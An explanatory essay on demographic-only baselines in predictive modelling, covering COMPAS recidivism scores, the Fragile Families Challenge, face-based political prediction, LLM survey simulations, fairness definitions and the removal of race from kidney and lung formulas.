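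The study included no intervention, such as comparing similar fractures in younger and older hands. It also didn't report whether age and sex predicted the type of fracture. Without that baseline, it isn't clear that the models could have used age and sex as a shortcut. Every hand was broken, so age and sex could not have helped distinguish broken hands from healthy ones.

Güler and colleagues add that skill at guessing demographics did not correlate with skill at diagnosing fractures. Their own figures for age point the other way:

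| Model | Correct fracture type | Average age error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 64.3% | 13.0 years |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.9% | 16.0 years |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 38.5% | 17.7 years |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.8% | 18.3 years |

The four models ranked in the same order at identifying fractures as at estimating age. With only four models, this would happen by chance one time in 24. Even if the match isn't due to chance, it doesn't show that the models used age to find fractures, since a model that is better at interpreting X-rays would probably do better at both tasks.

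## What have such baselines shown in predictions about people's lives and views?

In two well-known attempts to predict what happens to people, a model with two or four variables did about as well as far more elaborate ones. The elaborate models clearly captured information beyond demographics in two other attempts, which predicted people's opinions.

| Prediction | What the simple model received | Simple model | Elaborate model |
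|---|---|---|---|
| New criminal charge within two years | Age, number of prior convictions | 67% accurate | 65% accurate |
| Six outcomes when a child is 15 | Mother's race, marital status and education, plus an earlier measure of the outcome | Slightly worse than the best entry | R² of 0.05 to 0.2 |
| Liberal or conservative, from a photo | Age, gender, white or not | AUC of about 0.59 (estimated) | AUC of 0.72 |
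| Answers to a social survey | A demographic profile | 60.4% accurate | 72.8% accurate |

The first two simple models are not demographic-only baselines, because they also include information about a person's past. A criminal record or a past school report can predict the future for reasons unrelated to age, sex or race.

These cases also differ from the medical ones in that a strong baseline need not mean that anyone collected the data badly. Demographics can be part of the cause, or at least a stable part of the pattern. Young defendants do face new charges more often than old ones, and a mother's education may affect her child's grades. In the invented lung study, by contrast, age predicted illness because the team compared pensioners with students.

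### Reoffending

Many American courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. COMPAS uses 137 variables from a questionnaire to score people from 1 to 10, and its owner keeps the formula secret (Rudin, Wang and Coker, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, 2018). In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica released the scores of 7,214 people from Broward County, Florida, and recorded who had faced a new charge within two years.

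Julia Dressel and Hany Farid then found that they could match COMPAS using only a defendant's age and number of prior convictions, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) reports accuracies of 67% for the two-variable model and 65% for COMPAS. Their model trained on seven facts about each defendant was 66.6% accurate, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, so the extra facts didn't improve accuracy.

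Always predicting "no new charge" would be right 54.9% of the time, based on the counts in Elements of Data Science's *Predicting Crime*, a teaching text that reworks the Florida data. COMPAS is therefore about ten percentage points more accurate than this baseline, and the two-variable model is about twelve points more accurate.

The comparison slightly favours the simple model, which Dressel and Farid trained to predict new charges in this one county. COMPAS produces a score from 1 to 10, and its 65% accuracy depends on ProPublica's decision to count anything above 4 as high risk, a cutoff that Elements of Data Science calls arbitrary. The two-point gap between the models could easily come from this. Still, the other 135 or so variables gave COMPAS no visible advantage.

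The simple model uses prior offences as well as demographics, though people often describe it as demographic-only. Even *Is your model predicting the past?* (2022), a paper about such baselines, lists the number of prior offences among the "demographic features" in the Florida data. A criminal record is past behaviour, or at least past contact with the police, and it makes a big difference. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* breaks down the same 7,214 people by several yes-or-no facts, which is enough to estimate an AUC for each with the earlier formula. The last row gives the same estimate for COMPAS, using ProPublica's cutoff.

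| Fact | Reoffenders | Others | Estimated AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 20 | 5.0% | 1.3% | 0.52 |
| Male | 84.7% | 76.9% | 0.54 |
| Black | 58.7% | 44.3% | 0.57 |
| Has a prior criminal record | 80.6% | 60.5% | 0.60 |
| COMPAS score above 4 | 62.6% | 32.3% | 0.65 |

(The row on criminal records assumes that the paper's table has "yes" and "no" the wrong way round. Read literally, it would mean that people with a record reoffended less often than people without one. The paper also counts slightly more reoffenders than ProPublica's two-year figure, but race has an AUC of 0.57 on either count.)

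Whether a defendant has a criminal record, regardless of its length, predicts reoffending better than race or sex does. Predicting a new charge for every Black defendant and nobody else would be 56.4% accurate, barely above the majority-class rate. Race and sex together would have an AUC of about 0.58 if they were unrelated within each group.

The row for age understates how predictive age is. Only 220 defendants were under 21, and risk keeps falling through adulthood, so a model with exact ages would score above 0.52. The table doesn't show how close a baseline using age, sex and race together would come to COMPAS.

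### Does COMPAS rely on age?

As with the X-ray models, an equal score doesn't show what COMPAS relies on. Rudin and colleagues tried to find out by reconstructing the secret formula.

They started from the company's documentation, which implies that only age and age at first arrest can lower the score, and everything else can only raise it. The lowest score at any given age should therefore belong to someone with no previous arrests and nothing worrying in the questionnaire. When the researchers plotted score against age, the lowest scores at each age formed a smooth curve, which should be the contribution of age alone.

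The raw score falls steeply with age among young people and more slowly later. The researchers estimate that it drops by 0.56 between ages 20 and 30, and by 0.21 between 50 and 60. The documentation describes a straight line, so either that description is wrong or the researchers' assumptions are.

They then subtracted the age curve and tried to use people's criminal histories to predict what was left, which worked surprisingly badly. Adding race hardly improved the predictions, and they concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. Their reconstruction is a conjecture, because they couldn't see the answers to many of the questions, including all those on work, education and drug use. But it is much better evidence about what COMPAS uses than any comparison of accuracies.

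COMPAS takes age as an explicit input, whereas the voice models could only pick it up from the sound. Nobody claimed that COMPAS had discovered risk independently of age. Route Fifty quoted Farid as asking, "So what exactly is software like COMPAS doing?" The complaint is that its long questionnaire and secret formula added no accuracy.

Dressel and Farid also used their results to question statistical prediction more broadly. They had recruited 400 people online and shown each of them 50 short descriptions of defendants. According to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, these volunteers were right 62% of the time on average, close to COMPAS. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, several of whom work for the federal courts, published a rejoinder. I think the two-variable result helps the defenders of statistical prediction, since that model is also a statistical tool and did at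 least as well as COMPAS. The result supports using a shorter formula that a judge can check by hand, which Rudin and colleagues also want.

These results are harder to interpret because ProPublica's label recorded new charges, and many people who commit crimes are never charged. Police and prosecutors also helped produce the records of prior convictions. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will have more prior convictions and more new charges, even if they behave like everyone else. Prior convictions would then predict the label well partly because the same institutions produced both.

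### Predicting how children's lives turn out

The Fragile Families Challenge is social science's closest equivalent to the ADHD competition. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues ran it with data from a study of thousands of American families who had a child around 2000, and they describe it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020).

Interviewers had spoken to the families when the child was born and at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9. They interviewed parents, teachers and eventually the children, tested vocabulary, measured height and weight, and took notes on the home. This produced 12,942 variables for 4,242 families. The researchers had also collected data at age 15 but not yet released it, so they could use it to test predictions.

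Teams had to predict six things about the family at that point: the child's school grades, the child's "grit" (a measure of perseverance), material hardship, eviction, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. They received the answers for half the families. The organisers used part of the other half for a public leaderboard and kept the rest hidden until the end.

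The organisers' benchmark was an ordinary linear or logistic regression with four predictors. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the time of the birth. The fourth was the outcome itself measured at age 9, or a closely related measure.

The score was a version of R², calculated on the hidden families:

R² = 1 − (the model's total squared error) / (the total squared error from guessing the training average for everyone)

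A perfect model scores 1, one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Guessing the average is therefore the baseline for this score, as guessing the majority class is for accuracy.

The best entries from the 160 teams scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. Salganik and colleagues report that the four-variable benchmark was only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many of the others. They chose the best entries using the hidden data, so those scores are very slightly too high.

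An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is about 11% smaller than it would be if the model predicted the average for everyone. The reduction is not 20% because R² uses squared errors, so the typical error falls to √0.8 of its original size. For an R² of 0.05, the reduction is 2.5%.

### How bad is an R² of 0.05?

When an event is rare, a prediction with a low R² can still be fairly useful. About 6% of the families in the training data had experienced an eviction, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*. Suppose a model picks out a tenth of all families and correctly gives them a 22% risk and everyone else a 4% risk. Its R² is only 0.05, but the families it picked out are five times as likely to face eviction as the rest. Its AUC is 0.64, close to that of COMPAS with its usual cutoff.

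The same R² means something different for job loss, which affected 21% of caregivers. To reach it, a model that picked out a tenth of families would need to give them a 48% risk and everyone else 18%, which would produce an AUC of 0.58. This is why *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* considers the Challenge's R² values hard to compare across outcomes.

Thousands of extra variables improved very little on the benchmark, which is probably a more important finding than the low scores themselves. Low scores don't prove that the predictions were useless. A lack of skill is an unlikely explanation for the small improvement, because the teams used very different methods and their predictions still resembled one another more than they resembled the truth. If one team had found a strong pattern that the others missed, its predictions should have stood out.

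The large errors also fell on the same families whichever method a team used. For eviction and job loss, these were the families who were evicted or lost a job. Some of that is unavoidable when an event is rare. Even the model in the example above gives every family a risk of 22% or less, so it will always look most wrong about those who lose their homes.

A child's life may change in the six years after the last interview, for example because a parent starts a new job or someone falls ill. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) followed up with in-depth interviews of 40 families to investigate why such predictions fail.

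### What a strong benchmark would have meant

The fourth variable, the earlier outcome, makes the benchmark hard to interpret as a test of demographics. If hardship at age 9 predicts hardship at 15, that may be because poverty persists, whatever the mother's race or education. Testing the three variables about the mother first, then adding the earlier outcome, would separate the two effects. The comparison with all four has a more practical use, which is to test whether a huge dataset is worth collecting for prediction when one already knows how the family was doing a few years ago.

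The baseline's own score is interesting here, unlike in the medical studies. Salganik and colleagues point out that predictable lives can be a sign of a rigid society. If three facts about a mother at her child's birth had predicted the child's grades almost perfectly, that would have been a disturbing discovery about America rather than an artefact.

They suggest that before government agencies adopt a complex predictive model in criminal justice or child protection, they check whether it beats a simple one in the place where staff will use it, and whether any improvement justifies the cost. Researchers may still have learned something from these families despite predicting poorly, as with the drug trial in the ADHD discussion.

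### Political views from photographs

The simple model was competitive in the first two cases, but not in Kosinski's (2021) *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, which used profile photos of 1,085,795 people to predict whether they were liberal or conservative.

The images came from Facebook and a dating website. An existing face-recognition network converted each cropped face into 2,048 numbers, and a logistic regression predicted political orientation from them. Kosinski calls the results accuracies, but they are AUCs. When shown one liberal and one conservative American user of the dating website, the model picked the conservative 72% of the time. People manage about 55% in similar tasks.

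Faces reveal age, gender and ethnicity, which are all related to political views. To control for them, Kosinski recalculated the AUC using only pairs of people of the same gender and ethnicity whose ages differed by at most a year, much like the age-conditioned AUC in the sleep challenge. The earlier formulas, applied to the paper's table of participants, also give an estimate of how well a demographic-only baseline would have done if the three variables are treated as unrelated.

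| Sample | Age, gender and white or not (estimated) | Face | Face, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dating site | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Canadian dating site | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| UK dating site | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| US Facebook | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The estimates are a little low because they use only two racial categories, white and non-white. Even so, demographics would have to predict far better than this to explain an AUC above 0.7, and the matched pairs confirm that they don't explain it.

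The matching relied on software that estimated each person's age from the photo. Kosinski reports that these estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with people's stated ages and a typical error of three years, but the two figures are inconsistent. With ages as varied as they were in this sample, a correlation of 0.65 would mean a typical error of at least six years, so some "matched" pairs may have differed considerably in age. This seems to matter little, because the AUC was still 0.71 when Kosinski matched people in a subset of the Facebook sample on their stated age and gender and on ethnicity as judged by a research assistant.

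The labels make the task easier than it sounds. Only half of the dating site's users had described themselves as liberal or conservative to any degree, and the study left out the centrists, the libertarians and the many who answered "don't know". A model that can tell liberals from conservatives will do worse on a random pair of citizens.

### Is it the face or the pose?

Matching doesn't control for anything else in a profile picture, and liberals and conservatives may choose different kinds of pictures. Kosinski measured some of the obvious cues. Head direction had an AUC of 0.58, with liberals more likely to face the camera directly, and emotional expression had an AUC of 0.57. Facial hair and glasses were almost useless. Together, these cues reached 0.59, well short of the full model's 0.73 on the same Facebook users.

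That gap doesn't show that anatomy explains the remainder, because the measured cues are few and rough. *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs* notes that nobody had yet used heat maps to check which parts of a photo drove such classifications, and so whether the face itself mattered.

A 2024 study by Kosinski, Poruz Khambatta and Wang controlled for many of the factors that critics had raised. Its predictions then correlated at 0.22 with people's politics, according to *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*. If the predictions and people's politics both follow bell curves, that corresponds to an AUC of about 0.60 for telling the more liberal half of a sample from the more conservative half. This AUC isn't directly comparable with the 2021 scores, which left out people in the middle of the political scale.

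The critics think that even this remainder may come from posture. Heat maps showed that the model relied mainly on the slant of the eyebrows, the nostrils, the outer lip and the edge of the jaw. The proportions of these parts of the face change most when someone tips their head forward, so a slight difference in how people habitually hold their heads could look like a difference in bone structure.

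Kosinski had already answered a version of this objection in 2021. He accepted that expression, pose and similar cues might explain the whole result, but argued that this hardly matters for privacy. People can't keep changing their expression to hide their politics, especially if they don't know which cues reveal them.

This is a fair reply for profile pictures, but I find it less convincing for the surveillance cameras that Kosinski also warns about, because people don't choose a flattering angle for those as they might for a dating site photo. If the signal comes from how people present themselves, it may largely disappear in pictures they didn't choose, while a signal from anatomy would remain. Controlling for demographics can't show which kind of signal it is, because pose and anatomy can both differ between people of the same age, gender and ethnicity.

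### Simulated people

Researchers have recently begun to ask language models to answer surveys as particular people would. The simplest way is to give the model a demographic profile of the person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested how much better a model does when given more information about the person. The current version of their study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

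The researchers recruited 1,052 American adults to talk to an AI interviewer for about two hours each, on topics from childhood to views on current issues. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes, and repeated it two weeks later. The model had to predict each person's answers to 150 questions without seeing those answers. The researchers removed questions that overlapped too closely with the interview.

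| What the prediction used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| A demographic profile | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

People don't always give the same answer twice, so no model can be expected to do much better than the 79.5% in the last row. The interview and survey answers closed about two-thirds of the gap between the demographic profile and that figure.

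The profile did hardly better than giving everyone the most common answer, even though the survey was full of political questions. Such profiles often include political orientation as well as age, gender and race, and political orientation should help with those questions. The most common answer is hard to beat, though, because finding it requires the sample's real answers, which the model never saw. The most common answers in the public 2022 survey were right 56.3% of the time on the 132 questions they covered.

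The baseline could also have been too weak, as in some of the medical studies. To check, Park and colleagues trained a smaller language model on other participants' answers to the same questions. It reached 62.2% with demographics alone and 75.2% with interviews and surveys. Training helped the demographic model a little, but it still scored 13 points lower.

An interview also reveals a person's age, job and family, so the interview model is a combined model, and its lead over the profile is the incremental value of everything else in the interview. Some of that value comes fairly directly from what people said, since the interviews contain the answer to about one question in ten and give some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

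### When a good-looking score hides a weak model

The personality results show why a demographic baseline needs a trivial one beside it. On a standard personality test, the demographic simulations had an average error of 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as predicting the sample average for everybody. Their predictions still had a correlation of 0.73 with people's real scores, probably partly because most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, which a model can predict without any information about the individual. Simulations based on both interviews and survey answers had an average error of 0.47.

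In five games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, interviews and survey answers didn't predict people's choices any better than a demographic profile did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with interviews and survey answers, 0.27 with a demographic profile, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21, so there was room for better predictions, but either the interviews lacked the necessary information or the model failed to use it.

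### What a small gap implies about stereotyping

Suppose a model is given a two-hour interview with a 70-year-old weekly churchgoer, but predicts her answers no better than a model given only her age and religion. One explanation is that the first model does not use the interview and instead gives the answers typical of an elderly churchgoer. It would then be right only about the views she shares with most elderly churchgoers.

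Overall accuracy can't confirm this, because a small gap can also mean that the interview contained nothing relevant, as may have happened with the games. Park and colleagues therefore used a more direct test, adapted from earlier work by Peng and colleagues. They compared how often a simulation agreed with the real person with how often it agreed with a second simulation that knew only the person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. As in McNemar's test, only the disagreements matter, which here are the questions that the person and the second simulation answered differently.

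When a model simulated people from their short descriptions of themselves, its answers matched the stereotype (what it would predict from a few demographic labels) more often than they matched the person, by 15.6 percentage points. Simulations based on interviews and surveys matched the person more often, but only by 3.6 points. Even with a detailed account of someone's life, the model's answers stayed fairly close to the stereotype.

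Stereotyping also distorts results for the population as a whole. In the real answers, the average correlation between an attitude and a person's ideology was 0.26. It was 0.57 in the demographic simulations and 0.38 in simulations that used interviews and surveys. The demographic simulations also varied only 70% as much as real people. Using them in place of a poll would make Americans seem more predictable, and more sharply divided by ideology, than they are.

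Demographic simulations also exaggerated the effects found in five published experiments, by a typical factor of 8.2, compared with 4.9 for the richest simulations. In one experiment, the demographic simulations showed a significant effect but the real participants did not.

Newer projects use similar controls. *S$^2$-MAS* (2026) simulates consumers on a very large scale. To measure how much the information about each respondent contributes, it compares its predictions with the most common answer to each question and with a matched-profile control. The first control would detect a model that gives everyone the popular answer. If the second replaces a respondent's details with those of a similar person, it would detect a model that predicts from the type of customer rather than from details specific to the individual.

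## Does the baseline reveal unfair treatment of a group?

A demographic-only baseline can't show whether a model treats a group unfairly. It measures how much the label varies between groups, while the usual definitions of fairness concern how the model's errors vary between them. Either kind of variation can be large when the other is zero.

### Two definitions of fairness

One definition of fairness requires a model to have the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate in every group. The true-positive rate, also called sensitivity, is the share of ill people whom the model flags. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy people whom it flags. Brown and colleagues used this definition, which they call separation, in their shortcut tests.

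Another definition concerns what a score means. A score is calibrated within groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. If a model gives some men and some women a risk of 30%, about 30% of those men and 30% of those women should turn out to be ill. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, write the condition for white (W) and Black (B) patients as

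E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

where Y is the outcome, R is the score and E is the average.

### Two invented examples

Suppose a town has two groups, A and B, of 1,000 people each, and half of each group is ill. Group membership doesn't predict illness, so the baseline has an AUC of 0.5. A scan model finds 90% of the ill people in group A but only 60% in group B. It misses 50 ill people in group A and 200 in group B, and the baseline doesn't reveal this difference.

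In a second town, 20% of group A and 60% of group B are ill. Group B contains 75% of the ill people and 33% of the healthy ones, so the earlier formula for yes-or-no attributes gives the baseline an AUC of 0.71. In both groups, the scan model correctly flags 80% of the ill people and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy ones. Its error rates are equal across the groups, even though group membership predicts illness fairly well.

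| Second town | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 160 of 200 | 480 of 600 |
| Healthy people flagged | 80 of 800 | 40 of 400 |
| Share of flagged people who are ill | 67% | 92% |

The last row shows that a flag is much more reliable in group B, so this model still fails the other definition. Making a flag equally reliable in both groups, while still finding 80% of the ill people in each, would require raising the false-positive rate in group B from 10% to 60%. An imperfect yes-or-no test can't meet both definitions when illness is more common in one group. A high baseline is therefore a sign that someone will have to choose between the two definitions.

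The baseline is an extreme case. In the second town, it gives everyone in group A a risk of 20% and everyone in group B a risk of 60%, which is perfectly calibrated. But with a cutoff of 50%, it flags everyone in group B and no one in group A, so it finds every ill person in group B and misses every ill person in group A. A task model that had learned only to recognise the groups would do the same.

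Unequal error rates can also have causes other than the model. In one of the X-ray collections that Glocker and colleagues used, Black patients were five to eight years younger on average than white and Asian patients. Fluid around the lungs showed in 33% of Black patients' scans, compared with 41% to 42% of scans from the other two groups. When the researchers resampled the test data to even out such differences, the gaps in error rates partly disappeared.

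The gaps can also change from one hospital to another. Yang and colleagues shrank the gaps in their chest X-ray models through training, but Trafton reports in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* that large gaps reappeared in some of these models at other hospitals. A hospital therefore needs to measure error rates on its own patients.

### When the label is biased

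All of this assumes that the label is correct. But a label may record arrests rather than crimes, as in the Florida data used to test COMPAS, or past diagnoses rather than illness, which misses sick people who never saw a doctor. Researchers then score the baseline and the task model against the same distorted label, so comparing the two can't reveal the distortion.

Obermeyer and colleagues found a large example in a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. At the hospital they studied, patients who scored in the top 3% were automatically identified for the program. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict the next year's medical costs. Its inputs included age and sex but not race.

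The algorithm looked fair when judged by costs but not when judged by health. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. At the score needed for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

The two results differ because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions. The researchers suggest reasons including poverty, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' attitudes. Even with perfect cost predictions, Black patients would have received lower scores for need than equally ill white patients.

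In the paper, Black patients' care cost 12% more than white patients' on average, but Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions. A baseline using only race would suggest that the two groups need similar amounts of help if it were trained on costs, but that Black patients need considerably more if it were trained on illness. Running the same baseline on two plausible labels can therefore reveal a problem that would be missed with only one.

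To estimate the harm, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real algorithm would probably raise it by less, because the simulation used illnesses from the year the algorithm was trying to predict.

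They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

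Switching from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters if the program is meant to save money.

The researchers then contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health with costs, without changing the inputs or the training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper appeared in October 2019, they were still working on a version for the manufacturer to release.

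### How to audit a model for proxies

Leaving out race did not protect patients in that case, and it often fails for another reason. Many inputs each carry a little information about a protected attribute, which can add up to a lot. Suppose ten measurements each predict a person's group with an AUC of 0.60. If they follow bell curves and are unrelated within each group, the earlier formula for combining scores gives an AUC of 0.79 for all ten together, and removing the most obvious proxy would hardly change that.

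A proxy audit measures how much of this information is available and how much of it reaches the model's output. It has two parts:

1. Train a separate classifier to predict the protected attribute from the task model's inputs.
2. Measure how well the task model's score predicts the attribute, first among people who have the illness and then among people who don't.

Researchers should run both parts within each label class, because a good diagnostic score predicts group membership whenever the illness is more common in one group. The invented towns show the difference. The table gives AUCs and assumes that the first town's model, like the second's, wrongly flags 10% of healthy people in both groups.

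| | Baseline: group predicts illness | Flag predicts group, everyone | Flag predicts group, ill people | Flag predicts group, healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town (unequal errors) | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Second town (equal errors) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An audit that ignored the diagnosis would make the second town's model look worse, even though its error rates are equal across groups. Running the audit separately for each diagnosis reveals the problem in the first town and correctly shows none in the second. Spisak's partial confounder test, described earlier, also conditions on the label.

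For a yes-or-no flag, this part of the audit only restates the gap in error rates, since a gap of 30 percentage points always gives an AUC of 0.65. It is more useful for a continuous score, because it can find differences between the groups that don't show up at a single cutoff.

A positive result doesn't prove unfair treatment. If the inputs predict race, the model could use race but may not. If the score predicts race among ill people, the model may be using a proxy for race, or one group may have more advanced disease that is easier to detect. The audit also depends on what the label measures. If the hospital in the cost example had grouped patients by spending, it would have compared Black and white patients with the same costs rather than patients who were equally ill.

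An auditor also needs to know each person's race. If a hospital deletes race from its records, and not just from the model's inputs, it can't check the model's error rates by race.

### Should a model use age, sex or race openly?

The main argument for including a protected attribute is that it improves calibration. In the second town, 84% of flagged people are ill. A model without group membership as an input would give every flagged person an 84% risk, which is too high for group A (67%) and too low for group B (92%). It would give every unflagged person a 13% risk, although a quarter of unflagged people in group B are ill. Adding group membership corrects the risks for flagged and unflagged people in both groups.

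An explicit race term is also easier to inspect. A reader can see in a published formula how the term changes a patient's result, and can recalculate the result without it. That is much harder with a neural network that has inferred race from an X-ray.

The case against using demographic information is strongest for race. In *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, KFF notes that social racial categories correlate poorly with genetic ancestry, and warns that using them may reinforce a discredited view of race as biological and add to existing disparities. If a group has worse health because of poor care or polluted air, a formula that treats its average as normal can make the harm look natural. The Digital Medicine Society favours removing harmful race-based algorithms. It acknowledges the worry that this could make tools less precise, but replies that doctors should tailor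 care using specific, relevant factors instead of broad racial categories.

Brown and colleagues make a similar distinction between attributes. They accept that age may cause disease, but they treat race as a social construct and consider any link between race and an enlarged heart on an X-ray akin to a spurious correlation.

A growing number of specialties and hospitals are giving up tools that take race into account, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). The kidney and lung formulas show the effects of this change.

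### Kidney function

Doctors use a blood test and the patient's age and sex to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. Two widely used formulas also multiplied the estimate by 1.159 or 1.210 if the patient was Black (HCPLive, 2026), which made Black patients' kidneys look healthier.

This mattered because patients who are not yet on dialysis start to build up waiting time for a transplant only when their estimate falls to 20. Suppose a Black patient and a white patient both have an estimate of 18 before any adjustment. The white patient qualifies. Multiplying by 1.159 raises the Black patient's estimate to 20.9, so that patient does not qualify until the unadjusted estimate falls to 17.3.

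Transplant programs have had to correct for this since January 2023. According to SRTR, the US registry of transplant recipients, a program must document that a Black candidate's estimate was above 20 with the race term but would have been 20 or below without it. The candidate's waiting time then starts on the date of that test.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that more than 21,000 candidates received corrections, with a median gain of 1.7 years. The average wait is three to five years. The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the change and then levelled off. UNOS (2024), which has long run the waiting list, found that a Black candidate's chance of a transplant within a year of joining the list rose by 3.2 percentage points.

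These are before-and-after comparisons, and the overall transplant rate was rising anyway. But HCPLive reports no significant change in transplants from deceased donors for candidates who weren't Black, which makes it more likely that the correction caused at least some of the increase.

The correction also missed many people. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that of 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital, 109 received extra waiting time and 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records. Removing race from the formula automatically helps future patients, but past patients need those old records to be compensated. McGovern (2026) reports in *From Equation to Equity* that hospitals have also adopted the new formula unevenly.

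In February 2026 a federal judge in Georgia allowed a Black veteran to sue UNOS over the old scores under Title VI, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programs (Caulder, 2026, *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit*). The Federalist (2026), a conservative outlet, quotes a federal rule, due to take effect in July 2026, that transplant decisions "should not be made on the basis of race". A critic could object to the waiting-time correction on the same grounds because it applies only to Black candidates, even though its purpose is to undo an earlier use of race.

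### Lung function

In a standard lung test, the patient blows into a machine, and a formula compares the result with the range expected for healthy people of the same age, sex and height. A result in the lowest 5% of that range suggests impairment. The 2012 formulas also used race, and predicted lower results for Black and Asian people than for white and Hispanic people. The race-neutral formulas that replaced them in 2022 use roughly an average across the groups. The American Thoracic Society and its European counterpart now endorse only the race-neutral formulas, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* (2024).

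Both versions predict symptoms, hospital admissions and deaths about equally well, with AUCs that differ by 0.011 at most. But many decisions depend on a fixed cutoff, and researchers projected large changes if the whole United States switched:

| | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Found to have impairment without blocked airways | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| Disqualified from firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
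| Yearly disability payments to veterans | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

These are projections, and the firefighting figures include people who would never apply for the job. The Association of Health Care Journalists reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned the estimates and expects a smaller effect.

The AUC hardly changed because the new formulas mostly trade one kind of error for another. At the usual cutoff, they detect more of the Black patients who are ill but also flag more of those who are healthy. For white and Hispanic patients, both rates fall. Someone who looked only at the AUC would conclude that the choice of formula doesn't matter.

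Whether the change helps a Black patient depends on the decision being made. A finding of impairment can bring disability payments or earlier treatment, but it can also lead to someone losing a job. In one study, surgeons who saw race-neutral results were less likely to recommend surgery to remove a Black patient's lung cancer. Some of these patients could miss a cure, while others could avoid a dangerous operation.

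It is also unclear which formula is more accurate, because both depend on who counted as healthy when researchers set the expected ranges. If some of the "healthy" Black volunteers had undetected lung damage, the race-based formula treated that damage as normal. If they were as healthy as the other volunteers, the race-neutral formula will wrongly flag more Black patients. Researchers would need a better measure of lung disease than the breathing test to tell how many of the new findings are real.
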